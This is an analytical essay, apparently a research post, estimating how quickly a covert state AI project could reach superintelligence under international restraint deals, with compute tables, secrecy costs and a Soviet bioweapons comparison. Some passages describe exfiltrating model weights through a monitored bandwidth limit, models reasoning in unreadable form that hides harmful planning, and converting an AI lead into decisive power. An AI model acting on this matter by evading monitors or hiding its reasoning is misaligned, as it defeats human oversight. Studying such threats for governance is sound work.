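The project also has to make the remaining progress needed to reach the automated coder. In recent years, the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year and methods have improved about threefold a year, so a year of frontier progress multiplies effective compute by about 15.

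| Start of the deal | Increase in effective compute still needed | Covert project's yearly gain | Time to reach an automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years before an automated coder | about 3,400-fold | ×1.3 to ×1.4 | 26 to 29 years |
| One year before | 15-fold | ×1.4 to ×1.7 | 5 to 8 years |
| After | none | ×1.7 to ×3.6 | already has one |

A later deal leaves the covert project with less progress to make and better AI to help make it. This supports one Plan A planner's view that a late start makes covert projects much more worrying. By the table's figures, delaying the deal by a year, from Plan A's start date to the arrival of the automated coder, would shorten the covert project by five to eight years.

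These times depend heavily on the rate of human-led progress. For a deal that begins one year before the automated coder, the high rate of 2 shortens the wait to two to three years, and the low rate of 1.05 lengthens it to 28 to 41 years. The calculation assumes that the project could already repeat the frontier's last training run and that its yearly gain stays constant. The times for the earliest deal are probably too long in one respect, because the project would build better AI tools over 26 years. They could be too short if ideas become harder to find faster than those tools improve, or if too many chips break.

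A project that starts after the automated coder exists has no such delay, but it still has to get from there to superintelligence. In December 2025, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 30% chance that this would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. These odds are for a leading developer that can keep adding chips. In some of the model's simulations, progress stalls after AI has taken over the research, and only more chips can restart it. A covert project has less computing power than any leading company, so it would run into that limit sooner. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also describes full self-improvement as a stage in which only computing power limits the pace.

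The late case also depends on which state cheats. If only American companies had built an automated coder when the deal began, a covert project elsewhere would need to steal it or complete the last step itself. Before automation, a six-month lag puts a state slightly behind. If automation had already made the leaders' research several times faster, the same lag could leave a state without an automated coder when the leaders have one. A late deal is therefore most dangerous if several states have the most advanced models, or if the developers guard them badly.

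These are strong reasons to begin early, but an early deal may be harder to reach. The planner who prefers an earlier start also thinks governments will be more willing to act once AI has larger effects on the world. An early deal would also have to last longer if its purpose is to give people time to make more advanced systems safe.

Governments also can't precisely time a deal for the year before an automated coder arrives. In December 2025, the same forecaster's central estimate for its arrival was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would come by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. Companies use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them, so an automated coder could exist for some time before officials knew about it. Negotiators could believe they had made a deal a year before an automated coder arrived when one already existed.

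## Adjusting for secrecy when the open world has slowed too

The estimates so far describe a covert project that works as freely as a company. A real one would have to hide, which slows research. The secrecy penalty is the share of its research pace that a project loses by hiding. It doesn't include the effect of chip shortages, because a project with few chips would be slow even if it worked openly.

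Nobody has measured this penalty for AI research, but its effect is easy to calculate for any assumed size. The table starts from the middle rate for human-led research, at which methods become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and holds that rate constant.

| Secrecy penalty | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for methods to become ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | ×1.30 | 8.8 years |
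| 10% | ×1.27 | 9.8 years |
| One third | ×1.19 | 13 years |
| Two thirds | ×1.09 | 26 years |

These times are the same whether the declared projects triple their efficiency every year or stand still, except for the effect of anything the covert project borrows from them. A deal doesn't restore the pace the covert project loses by hiding, but it can remove the advantage its rivals get from working in the open. A project with a two-thirds penalty falls behind faster than it would without the penalty if the declared projects are advancing quickly, but gains 9% a year on them if they have halted.

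### Closed teams and missing reviewers

Secret projects usually divide their staff into compartments, so that a single spy or defector can give away only part of the work. AI research would need strict compartments. RAND, an American research organisation, points out that algorithmic insights exist in code, documents and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. But researchers also solve problems by talking to each other. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a study of state and terrorist weapons programmes, found that covert programmes suffer more from organisational obstacles than others do, because secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge.

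A recent episode at METR shows the same problem on a small scale. METR was preparing a report on the risk that AI companies might lose control of their models, and for several months only a small group of its staff could see everything the companies had shared. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a METR researcher who ran the process, reports that many new considerations came up once the group could talk to more people. In a related exercise, only one employee had access, and he spent three weeks hiding what he knew from his manager. METR was assessing models, not building them, and the account gives no figure for the time lost to the restrictions.

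A deal would probably make the compartments stricter, because a leak could then lead to sanctions or, under MIRI's treaty, the destruction of the country's AI infrastructure. Without a deal, a leak reduces a project's lead. More capable AI could make the compartments less strict, since a project that needs very few people has less reason to divide its staff.

A covert team also gets no outside criticism of its work, whereas declared developers learn from peers who question their results and rivals who try their methods. Automatic tests can partly replace this criticism. For example, a program can mark mathematics answers without anyone outside knowing. Such tests are less help in deciding which idea to try in a large training run, and a project with few chips lacks the compute to recover from many wrong choices. A deal that restrains open development doesn't change this disadvantage.

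Under a halt, the team would also have fewer new publications to read. This would slow the team and a project that wasn't hiding equally, so the slowdown belongs to the diffusion share in the pace condition. Under Plan A, the team could read nearly all declared research and other people's criticism of it, but it still couldn't ask anyone to check its own unpublished methods.

### Who would work there

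A covert project has to recruit from a small group of specialists without telling most of them what the job is. It also has to vet them, and a deal restraining open development doesn't make that quicker. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a standard American government background check can take months or even years. A secret American project might be unable to clear many of the people it wanted, because by some measures nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China. A Chinese project might find those researchers easier to clear, but would first have to persuade the ones working abroad to return.

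A halt does make more specialists available. MIRI expects a company like OpenAI to stop creating new models and only build products from existing ones, which would leave many of its researchers without the work they were hired for. A commenter on MIRI's proposal predicted that a surprisingly large number of researchers would then be willing to work even for drug cartels. MIRI replied that social and ideological pressure would deter people, as would government efforts like those against terrorist recruitment. Its treaty would also fund safer research posts for former AI developers, so a cheat would have to offer them more. Neither side has evidence of how many would accept such an offer.

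The same treaty would make specialists much easier to watch. It would forbid citizens of member states from funding, hosting, teaching or equipping banned research anywhere, and those who broke the rule by moving abroad would risk arrest. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. The United States and China would place auditors inside companies that used to do frontier research, much as the US government keeps two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power station.

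A state running a covert project wouldn't enforce these rules against its own staff, but foreign auditors could still notice if a well-known researcher left a declared company and nobody could explain where they had gone. Under Plan A, fewer specialists would be idle because the companies would still be developing models. The effect of a deal on hiring therefore depends on how many specialists it leaves idle and how much it increases surveillance. Surveillance probably matters more than idleness for famous researchers, but less for the much larger number whom foreign auditors don't know by name.

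The only available estimate of how much losing the best people would slow progress is the MIRI researcher's guess that, without the top 500, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate. The researcher calls such figures "uncertain gut estimates" and offers no data or model for them. The closest thing to support is the common belief that only hundreds of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies are critical to progress.

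The guess implies that talent is extremely concentrated. If all 5,000 were equally productive, losing 500 would remove a tenth of the research labour. The middle estimate gives researchers a weight of two-thirds, so progress would slow by only 7%. For progress to fall to a third of its previous pace, the top 500 would have to supply about 80% of the useful labour. This is possible, because a few people choose the directions that thousands of others follow. But some of the others would presumably fill the empty jobs and learn to do them, and MIRI itself puts attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000.

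The guess also can't serve directly as a secrecy penalty. It applies to a world in which all 500 have stopped, but a state with its own frontier companies would already have some of them and might recruit more. If the guess is right, a project with none of them would lose about two-thirds of its pace, while one with its share might lose little. The guess also depends on people still driving the research, which may stop being true as AI takes over more of it.

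### Money and security

A state can do without customers more easily than a company can. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that secretive companies might still sell weaker models to raise money, but a project with a state budget wouldn't need to. MIRI's figure of $500,000 for 16 H100-equivalents works out at about $31,000 each, so 500,000 of them would cost around $16 billion, which a large state could pay.

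The lack of customer feedback would be a bigger handicap for the covert project than the lack of revenue. Users show a developer which tasks its model fails at, which helps it choose what to train next. The declared companies would keep this advantage under a moving ceiling. They would still get feedback on their existing models under a halt, but they couldn't use it to train better ones, so it would no longer give them an advantage over the covert project at the frontier.

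Security takes time as well as money. Engineers on an isolated network can't freely use outside software or online services, and every new supplier or employee is another possible leak. A deal would add to this burden. Under MIRI's treaty, members would pool intelligence and could demand an inspection within 24 hours if they had credible grounds for concern.

But a deal could also slow declared developers by imposing security rules. Under Plan A, for example, guarded data centres would log everything their researchers did. Suppose such rules slowed declared research by a fifth, and the need to hide slowed the covert project by a third. The covert project's pace relative to its rivals' would then fall by only a sixth.

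### Publishing research or restricting it

How much a covert project could copy from declared developers depends partly on the kind of progress they make. A short paper can describe a new network architecture. A better optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights at each step of training, may take only a few lines of code. Plan A predicts that methods like these will spread easily.

They expect other kinds of progress to spread much less: large libraries of practice tasks (called training environments), software designed around particular chips, and methods that work only at large scale. A covert team could read a description of a training environment but would still have to build thousands of its own. It would have to rewrite software made for a huge cluster of the newest chips, and it might gain nothing from a method that needs more chips than it has.

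The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would publish the first sort of progress almost immediately. Weights, some datasets and some training settings would stay in a database that no person could view directly. The limit of one megabyte a second on outgoing data would also slow the release of other large files. At that rate, a one-megabyte paper would take a second to send, while ten trillion words of training text, about 60 terabytes, would take nearly two years.

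The planners accept that algorithms would probably leak to covert projects, but they worry more about poor regulation. Officials who want to know whether a new method is dangerous now have to rely on employees of the company that developed it, who have an obvious conflict of interest. If research were public, rival companies and academics could check the company's claims, and courts could check the regulators. Planned Obsolescence adds that outside scientists wouldn't have to work out in advance which information to ask for.

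Publication is also meant to remove the reward for hoarding discoveries. The planners give the example of a model that reasons in a form people can't read instead of in English. Many researchers would regret losing readable reasoning because it helps them notice when a model is planning something harmful. But each company has a reason to investigate the alternative in case a rival succeeds with it first. Under full publication, each company would see at once if a rival made a serious attempt, so it could safely leave the alternative alone.

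One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion thinks this overstates the effect, because a company that used a discovery first would still have an advantage. Another warned that publication is irreversible. The planners add that publication might lead companies to avoid safety research whose results could embarrass them. Planned Obsolescence supports publication but doubts that governments will achieve it, because companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States much of its lead.

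A critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion wants nearly the opposite policy. Only researchers with security clearances would have access to advanced methods, and spreading them would be a serious crime. American and Chinese officials would always be present in each other's laboratories. The critic cites American restrictions on military radar and nuclear weapons research, which have lasted for decades, as precedents. The critic argues that most advances in AI came from researchers who gave their discoveries away, as Google did when it published the transformer, so stopping this would drastically slow the whole field.

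One of the planners replied that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to the idea if governments wanted it and could limit the damage. Another participant raised a more serious problem. If someone in a supervised laboratory discovered a way to build superintelligence with very few chips, both governments would know, because their officials would be in the room, and each could use the method secretly. The critic conceded this and put the chance of human extinction within three years in that case at 95%, but saw the benefit of restrictions as delaying such a discovery.

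This exchange suggests that restrictions would slow projects most in states that have no officials inside the laboratories. They would have less effect on the United States or China, the two states most able to gather chips for a covert project. Auditors can remember an architecture just as researchers can, so each government could pass what it learned to its own secret team.

Restrictions on publication would also give declared developers some of the covert project's problems, including closed teams, slow vetting and few outside reviewers. Declared developers would slow down, so the covert project would fall behind them more slowly. An official who mainly fears that somebody will build a superintelligence might accept this, because the covert project would also have less to copy. An official who mainly fears a foreign state with a secret lead has more reason to prefer publication, provided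 that most of the declared developers' progress comes from things a reader can't copy.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows what a secret project can do after its main rival stops. The United States announced the end of its offensive programme on 25 November 1969. It destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted its facilities to other uses, according to Leitenberg in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States, and both countries joined the resulting Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

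At about the same time, the Soviet leadership decided to build a very large new programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision between 1969 and 1971. The existing programme dated from the 1920s and used germs found in nature. The new one would use genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war.

The Soviet bioweapons programme grew to include five military facilities and nearly 50 research institutes and factories, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. The civilian institutes worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a discussion of Ouagrham-Gormley's research, repeats a claim that Soviet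 output reached hundreds of tons for anthrax and dozens of tons for plague and smallpox. The source is a newspaper report about a defector, so the quantities are uncertain. But the American programme had ended, so the Soviet Union would have been far ahead of the United States even if it had produced much less.

Secrecy didn't prevent this lead, although it made the work less efficient. Eden and colleagues relay Ouagrham-Gormley's finding that secrecy, together with rigid central planning, shortages and political interference, led staff to focus on following procedures and even to fake results. Her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* argues more generally that the measures a programme needs to avoid detection conflict with the conditions for producing knowledge. The Soviet case doesn't show how large this effect is, because secrecy was only one of several problems. The American programme had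 also been weak, mainly because it was badly coordinated and had a low priority. A state committed to a secret programme may therefore outperform a less secretive state that gives its own programme low priority.

Compartmentalization also failed to keep everything secret. Even Biopreparat's managers weren't supposed to know about decisions at the top, but Zilinskas reports that its scientists learned of some plans from military colleagues, at work and while relaxing. The official documents remain secret, so historians know about those plans largely from scientists who later defected or wrote about their work.

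Western governments discovered the programme's full size only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. By then it had violated the convention for more than fifteen years, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation and ordered the programme to stop in 1992, but later Russian officials again denied the violation. Outsiders still don't know how much of the programme Russia has dismantled.

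In the late 1960s, American officials ran a deception campaign that falsely implied the United States had a hidden biological weapons programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Federation of American Scientists) summarises a book in which Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign a "horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. They think this false belief at least led Soviet officials to increase production of anthrax weapons, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). Similarly, a restraint deal that leaves each side convinced the other is cheating could motivate a covert AI project.

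There is little sign that the lead brought any strategic benefit. *Book review*, an essay about Ouagrham-Gormley's book, accepts her conclusion that the Soviet and other programmes achieved little of military value despite enormous spending, though without having checked the evidence. The Soviet Union also couldn't openly threaten anyone with a programme it denied having. When Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said publicly in 1938 that the country was "fully prepared" to use biological weapons in retaliation, the civilian leaders considered it a gross indiscretion, because they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had them. After 1972, a similar boast would have amounted to admitting a treaty violation. The weapons might still have mattered if a major war had come.

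The comparison between biological weapons and AI is weakest on their benefits. Stocks of anthrax are useful mainly for killing people, and having more of them doesn't help scientists invent better weapons. A state could use advanced AI every day for espionage or weapons design without revealing what it had. The AI could also help develop its successor, so a small lead might grow.

A covert AI project would also be easier to detect than the Soviet bioweapons programme in some ways, and might be harder in others. The 1972 convention had no inspectors, and a programme can grow germs in the same kind of equipment that makes vaccines. A serious AI deal would include inspections, and only a few factories make the chips a covert project needs. But the Soviet programme employed people at dozens of sites, and a few of them eventually exposed it. A project that relied on AI systems to do its research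 might have far fewer people who could defect.

The Soviet programme could also draw new ideas from published biology research, a kind of source that some AI deals would cut off. Soviet biology was behind the West's, and Zilinskas describes how its scientists used the promise of weapons to persuade the government to invest in genetic engineering. The convention banned the weapons but left scientists free to pursue and publish ordinary biology. A covert AI project could likewise use published research under a deal that restricted large training runs but left research open. Under MIRI's treaty, which would also ban the research, it would have to make most of its discoveries itself.

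## Putting the estimate together

In one branch of Plan A's scenario, a covert project hides 500,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat fewer than Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, one of the planners says that about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 would be used for AI research. Open researchers would then have 200 times as much compute as the covert project.

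### Closing a 200-fold shortfall

Suppose a halt freezes the open frontier, and the project's chips all keep working but it can't get more. Better methods then have to make up the whole shortfall. If methods become *r* times as efficient each year, the wait in years is:

ln 200 ÷ ln *r*

A threefold yearly gain closes the 200-fold gap in 4.8 years, which is the natural logarithm of 200 (5.3) divided by that of 3 (1.1). The table also uses the sixfold rate from Ho and colleagues' combined tests and the two higher rates from MIRI's study of catch-up progress. The last column assumes that the project achieves only a third of each rate on a logarithmic scale.

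| Industry's yearly gain in efficiency | Wait at the full rate | Wait at a third of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| ×3 | 4.8 years | 14.5 years |
| ×6 | 3.0 years | 8.9 years |
| ×16 | 1.9 years | 5.7 years |
| ×60 | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |

A well-staffed project with a thirtieth of a leading company's chips could at first manage a gain of about 1.44 times a year, which is a third of the threefold rate on a logarithmic scale. The middle estimate of 1.3 times a year, which allows for ideas becoming harder to find, implies a wait of 20 years.

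The two highest rates measure how quickly developers reproduce a capability that already exists, which is what a covert project would be doing if it retrained models to reach the old frontier. But the developers behind those rates were adding chips and could imitate new, stronger models every few months. A covert project under a halt could do neither, so a wait of only one or two years is very unlikely.

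The 200-fold figure also overstates the project's disadvantage in one respect, because it compares a single project with every open researcher in the world. One planner estimates that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of a leading company's computing power. Closing that gap would take 3.1 years at the threefold rate and 9.3 years at a third of that rate.

Even that comparison includes all the work a company's chips do, most of which isn't training its best model. If the largest training run at the start of 2029 uses 5 × 10²⁷ operations, 500,000 chips could repeat it in ten months if they did nothing else. The waits in the table are therefore better read as the time a covert project needs to match the open world's earlier research capacity. It could probably match the best model from that earlier date sooner.

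### Starting with the old weights

A project that has saved the weights of the best pre-deal model is level with the frozen frontier on the first day, so the time it needs to match that model falls from 4.8 or 14.5 years to zero. A state that has only open-weight models starts perhaps four to seven months behind. The important wait is then the time needed to build a model better than any from before the deal.

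Suppose the dangerous capability lies one year beyond the old frontier at the old rate of progress. A year of frontier progress multiplies effective compute by about 15, so a model with that capability, built with pre-deal methods, would need 15 times the old frontier's 5 × 10²⁷ operations, or 7.5 × 10²⁸. One reader of Plan A gives a similar figure, 4 × 10²⁸ operations, for what the fictional company in *AI 2027* used to develop its superintelligence.

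The project's 500,000 chips perform about 6.25 × 10²⁷ operations a year. If it uses a quarter of the chips for a final training run that lasts a year, the run gets about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations. Methods must therefore become 48 times as efficient before the run begins. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.3 each year, this takes nearly 15 years, and the run adds another year.

Continuing to train the old model instead of starting again saves the project at most a fifteenth of the training computation, which is worth about three months of progress in methods. The old model helps much more by doing research. If the deal begins a year before an automated coder exists, the model might let the staff work five times as fast, which Redwood Research guesses would double the pace of progress. A secrecy penalty of one third would then cancel part of that gain.

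| Assumptions | Yearly gain in efficiency | Total wait |
|---|---|---|
| People do the research, with no need to hide | ×1.30 | 16 years |
| The held model doubles the pace | ×1.69 | 8 years |
| Secrecy then costs a third of the pace | ×1.42 | 12 years |

Twelve years is a reasonable central estimate for a project with these chips under a halt, but it is weak because it depends on a chain of guesses, several of which could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

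### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one assumption of the twelve-year case at a time and keeps the others fixed. The assumptions that affect the result most come first.

| Input | Range | Shortest wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether progress speeds up or slows down | each doubling of efficiency 24% quicker than the last, or the same absolute gain every year | 7.5 years | about 100 years |
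| Yearly gain from human-led research | ×2 to ×1.05 | 5 years | 61 years |
| Hidden H100-equivalents | 2.8 million to 200,000 | 4.5 years | 20 years |
| Speedup from AI | 4.9 times to none | 5.5 years | 23 years |
| Secrecy penalty | none to two thirds | 8 years | 23 years |
| Chips that fail each year | none to 20% | 12 years | 32 years |
| Distance to the dangerous capability | half a year to two years of old progress | 8 years | 20 years |
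| Largest pre-deal training run | 5 × 10²⁷ to 6 × 10²⁸ operations | 12 years | 19 years |
| Industry's yearly gain in efficiency | ×6 to ×3 | 9 years | 12 years |

The top row comes from the disagreement about whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration. If the AI workforce grows as methods improve, and returns to research match the central estimates for leading companies, the project finishes in under eight years. If the workforce stays fixed and ideas become harder to find as fast as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, a 48-fold improvement takes about a century. A project with few chips would probably fall between the two, because it would have plenty of AI labour but could not run enough experiments.

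Having fewer hidden chips delays a covert project in two ways. It makes the final training run smaller, so methods have to improve further before the project can train the model it wants. It also slows the research that improves those methods. With only the first effect, a cut from 500,000 chips to 10,000, the low end of MIRI's range, would lengthen the wait from 12 years to 23. With both effects, and a weight of one third on experiments, the wait would be about 83 years. Finding hidden chips is therefore very valuable, even though a model's capability rises slowly with the computing power used to train it.

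Most of the published disputes are about the industry's rate of algorithmic progress, but this rate affects the estimate least. A higher rate suggests that a covert team could also improve its methods faster. But it also means that a year of frontier progress was a larger gain in effective compute, so the dangerous capability is further away. At a sixfold rate, the project's own gain from human-led research rises from 1.3 to 1.5, while a year of progress at the old frontier pace grows from 15-fold to 30-fold. Together, these changes shorten the project's wait for the dangerous capability by less than three years.

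The size of the last pre-deal run is uncertain because training runs have recently grown faster than the world's stock of chips. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about 6 × 10²⁸ operations by the start of 2029 instead of 5 × 10²⁷. A covert project with a fixed stock of chips would then need more time to reach the next step, if that step requires a larger run.

This estimate assumes that AI keeps improving roughly as it has so far. Another reader of Plan A pointed out that a human brain may need only about a petaflop, or 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of one H100. By that measure, 500,000 chips could run as many human-like minds. A team that knew how to build such a mind would have no shortfall, and we can't use training runs to calculate when someone might learn how.

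### The AI Futures Project's projection

The most detailed projection of a covert project's progress comes from Plan A. A co-author says in the AI Futures Project's discussion that the projection combines a model of AI progress with a model of "black sites", or secret data centres. A supplement on covert projects explains the analysis, but the figures below come from the planners' replies to readers and from summaries of the plan.

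The scenario has also been edited since it was published in July 2026. For example, one early reader misread an employment figure and later found a clarifying note beside it. Numbers quoted in the first weeks of discussion may therefore differ from those in the current text.

According to the AI Futures Project's announcement, the scenario assumes that companies would reach superintelligence in 2030 without a deal. With a deal, a covert project would need much longer. Astral Codex Ten puts the time to a decisive advantage at "somewhere north of a decade". In one reader's interpretation of the branch about a Chinese covert project, the project reaches AI that outperforms the best human experts ("top-expert-dominating AI") in 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044.

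It is unclear how many chips this result assumes. The branch gives the project 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's stock. The planners' median is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance of detection. Scott Alexander gives his estimate of "north of a decade" for the 1.5% of chips that inspectors fail to trace, which would be 3 million. The calculation that gave twelve years for 500,000 chips would give six and a half years for 1.5 million and a little over four for 3 million.

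The two calculations also describe different deals. Under Plan A, the project could use much of what declared researchers published. If open methods improved by 1.5 times a year and 67% of that progress leaked, the wait would fall from twelve years to about seven. Plan A's longer wait must therefore come from slower research, a more distant target, or both. Its model is far more detailed than a calculation with nine inputs, so the difference doesn't show that Plan A is wrong. But it does mean that "more than a decade" isn't a cautious estimate that would hold under most changes to the assumptions.

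A closer comparison is the same co-author's example of a covert project in a world without a chip industry, where a team with 100,000 chips achieves a tenfold to hundredfold gain in efficiency over ten years. That means efficiency grows by a factor of 1.26 to 1.58 a year. Under the assumptions behind the twelve-year figure, it would grow by a factor of about 1.23 a year, or nearly eightfold in a decade. The planners therefore seem to expect slightly faster research from a covert team than the twelve-year estimate implies.

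The planners' best guess is that a covert project in the scenario has about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert-dominating AI undetected before 2040. They think there is around a 50% chance that the deal itself will collapse or seriously weaken by then.

The 10% estimate depends on both whether the project is fast enough and whether anyone finds it. If inspectors had a 70% chance of finding it in time, regardless of its speed, the project would have to be fast enough in about a third of cases for the overall chance to be 10%. A central estimate of more than a decade is therefore compatible with a considerable risk that the project is much quicker. Most of the protection may come from detection. The planners think a project this size would very likely be discovered even without the lie detectors and better monitoring they expect by 2040, though they are less sure of it in that case.

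The planners also say that members of their team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and that they remain substantially uncertain. Timing is one reason to take that uncertainty seriously. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, but in the scenario the infrastructure for Plan A isn't ready until 2030. If his median is right and governments keep to the scenario's dates, a covert project could start with a model that already does most of the research.

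### Why one year's work would take more than ten

The reader who worked out the dates of 2043 and 2044 found them baffling. On this reader's account, the pause takes full effect in early 2030, about a year before an unrestrained race would reach superintelligence in 2031. The reader asked why a covert project should need more than ten years to do that year of work.

Other features of the plan made the delay seem even stranger. Declared companies would publish nearly all their algorithmic insights, so the covert project wouldn't have to rediscover them. The project also seemed to start with fairly weak AI, although much stronger models would be in use worldwide by then. The reader asked, "Don't they just have to finish the last mile?" The reader added that China would be unlikely to accept a deal that kept its models a year behind American ones, and would demand at least the right to catch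 up. A Chinese covert project would then begin at the frontier.

One of the planners answered that computing power is a key driver of progress and that the project would have very little of it. The planner agreed that algorithm leaks also matter, which is why Plan A relies mainly on more chips.

Whether this explains the delay depends on how strongly progress responds to computing power. If progress were proportional to computing power, a project with a two-hundredth of the chips would need 200 years to do one year's work. If progress varied with the cube root, as a weight of one third for experiments implies, the project would need about six years. With the square root, it would need 14 years, which is very close to the reader's dates. A delay of this length is plausible, but only if the response is in the middle of a wide range, and nobody has measured it.

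Comparing the project with the whole world probably also overstates the delay, because the company that wins an open race would have only some of the research chips, and much of its rivals' work would duplicate its own. Against one leading company with thirty times the project's computing power, the square root gives five and a half years.

In that reply, the planner didn't directly address models the project could reuse. Another reply partly addresses this for the newest permitted models. In it, a planner said that a covert team would find it very hard to use the legal expert-level models for AI research without detection, because the data centres would monitor what the models were doing. The team could perhaps get help with ordinary programming, but without the weights it couldn't run a hundred thousand copies on secret research.

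That defence depends on the weights staying in the guarded data centres. Astral Codex Ten says copying them out over the permitted connection would take decades. But at one megabyte a second, a 10-terabyte model (ten trillion parameters at one byte each) would take about four months to copy if nothing else used the connection, and 30 years would be enough for nearly 1,000 terabytes. Other traffic would slow a thief down, and monitors might well notice the theft. Still, the speed limit alone would give decades of protection only if future models were far larger or the data centres allowed much less traffic.

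Old open-weight models raise a separate problem, because nobody can monitor or recall them. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion objected that developers might use newly published techniques to make existing open models dangerous. Another participant replied to the rest of the comment but not to this point. This is a strong objection to publishing methods that can be applied to a finished model, such as the training method that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1.

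The estimate also depends on which pre-deal models the project has. The planner's answer about chips is partly right, because even a project with a model close to the goal needs chips for the experiments and training run that produce the next one, so the final step can be slow. But a chip shortage would hardly stop the project from using the old model as a researcher, since by the earlier estimate a small share of its chips could run thousands of copies. How much those copies speed up the work depends on how good they are. The central estimate is twelve years if the project starts with a model from a year before the automated coder, but it could be less than half that if the project starts with an automated coder, even with no more chips.

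The reply gives good reason to expect a covert project to be several times slower than an open race. It doesn't establish a delay of more than ten years, and it is weakest if the deal comes late and the project starts with the best models of the day. A deal that gave China the parity the reader describes would make it more likely that the project starts with such models.

### A shadow project to measure the danger

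Under a halt, governments would have no way to check these estimates against real results, because the only people who knew how fast research could go on a small stock of chips would be the ones breaking the agreement. MIRI has considered a supervised "shadow" project that would help provide this evidence. International authorities would give the project only as many chips as they thought a covert one might have, and watch how far it got.

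Such a project would measure several of the most important inputs directly. After two years, methods would be 1.1, 1.7 or 4 times as efficient, depending on whether human-led progress was at the low, middle or high rate. The authorities could tell these cases apart long before a covert project with 500,000 chips was likely to finish. They could also learn how much an old model helps with research and how many chips fail each year. They would need longer to learn whether ideas become harder to find, because steady and slowing progress differ little in the first few years.

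Other inputs would remain unknown. The authorities would have to guess how many chips to give the project, and the results wouldn't show whether they had guessed right. Supervised staff wouldn't work under the same secrecy as a covert team, although the authorities could imitate some of it by keeping groups apart. Another team could also make a lucky discovery that the shadow project missed, so five years without a remarkable result would be reassuring about the typical covert project but much less so about an exceptional one.

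The MIRI researcher who discusses the idea has mixed feelings about it. Sometimes it seems like a proposal that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff", because the authorities would be building towards superintelligence in response to a rival project that might not exist. At other times it seems more like ordinary security practice, in which a company pays people to attack its own systems to find the weak points first.

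The first reaction comes from doubt that international authorities could safely oversee the development of superintelligence. If they could, MIRI would see little need for a halt and would instead favour a worldwide version of the safety policies that AI companies have adopted, under which developers continue but must meet stricter conditions as their models become more capable. MIRI thinks that approach would be safer than the present race but would still leave an unacceptable chance of losing control. A shadow project would bring back some of that risk.

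But the researcher also thinks it sounds bad to know nothing about what a covert project could do, especially if the agreement lasts for decades and the uncertainty keeps growing. MIRI leaves the question to the agreement's negotiators and notes that they might find other ways to study the threat.

A shadow project could also help the covert developers whose progress it was meant to measure. They could copy its new methods after a halt had removed every other source, and the officials supervising it would come from the states most able to run a covert project of their own. Governments could use its results only if people outside the laboratory received them, though the authorities could report just the improvement in efficiency and keep the methods secret.

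A more limited version would avoid some of the danger. The authorities could ask the team to reproduce an old model with less and less computation, and forbid it to train anything more capable. That would show how quickly methods improve on a fixed stock of chips without advancing capabilities past the old frontier. But the team would be measuring catch-up progress, which is usually easier than reaching a capability first. Its more efficient methods would also still be what a covert project needed.

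## Judging how large a lead would matter

Analysts usually measure a lead in AI by how many months a follower would need to reach the leader's present position. That time depends on the follower's speed, which a restraint deal changes. Suppose a covert project is ahead of the declared projects by one year of progress at the pre-deal pace. Declared projects moving at 20% of that pace would need five years to reach the same point, and halted ones would never reach it. If the declared projects abandoned the deal and returned to the old pace, they would need a year, or perhaps only a few months if they had a large stock of unused chips.

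It is more useful to compare the lead with the time the project needs to exploit it. Suppose the project needs time *C* to convert a better model into military, cyber or economic power. Its rivals take time *N* to notice and a further time *R* to respond. The project gains a usable advantage only if:

*C* < *N* + *R*

Rivals can respond without catching up. They could repair their computer networks, build up their forces, attack the project or restart their own AI development. *R* is the time until the quickest of these takes effect. If rivals notice after a year and can respond in four months, the project has plenty of time to prepare a cyberattack that takes two months, but not to build a new missile defence that takes three years.

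*The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a 2025 review of the debate, defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead that its holder can maintain or widen indefinitely. This is a much higher standard than the one for a strategic lead, which only has to change what one state can force on another.

### From a better model to power

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expects a national project that seeks dominance to automate AI development first and then use the result to automate the development of other technologies. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise treat an intelligence explosion separately from the explosions in technology and industry that might follow it. A covert project would have to take four steps:

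1. Train the better model.
2. Run enough copies of it to produce plans, designs or software that rivals can't match.
3. Build, test and deploy what the copies have designed, which may take laboratories, factories, raw materials and trained operators.
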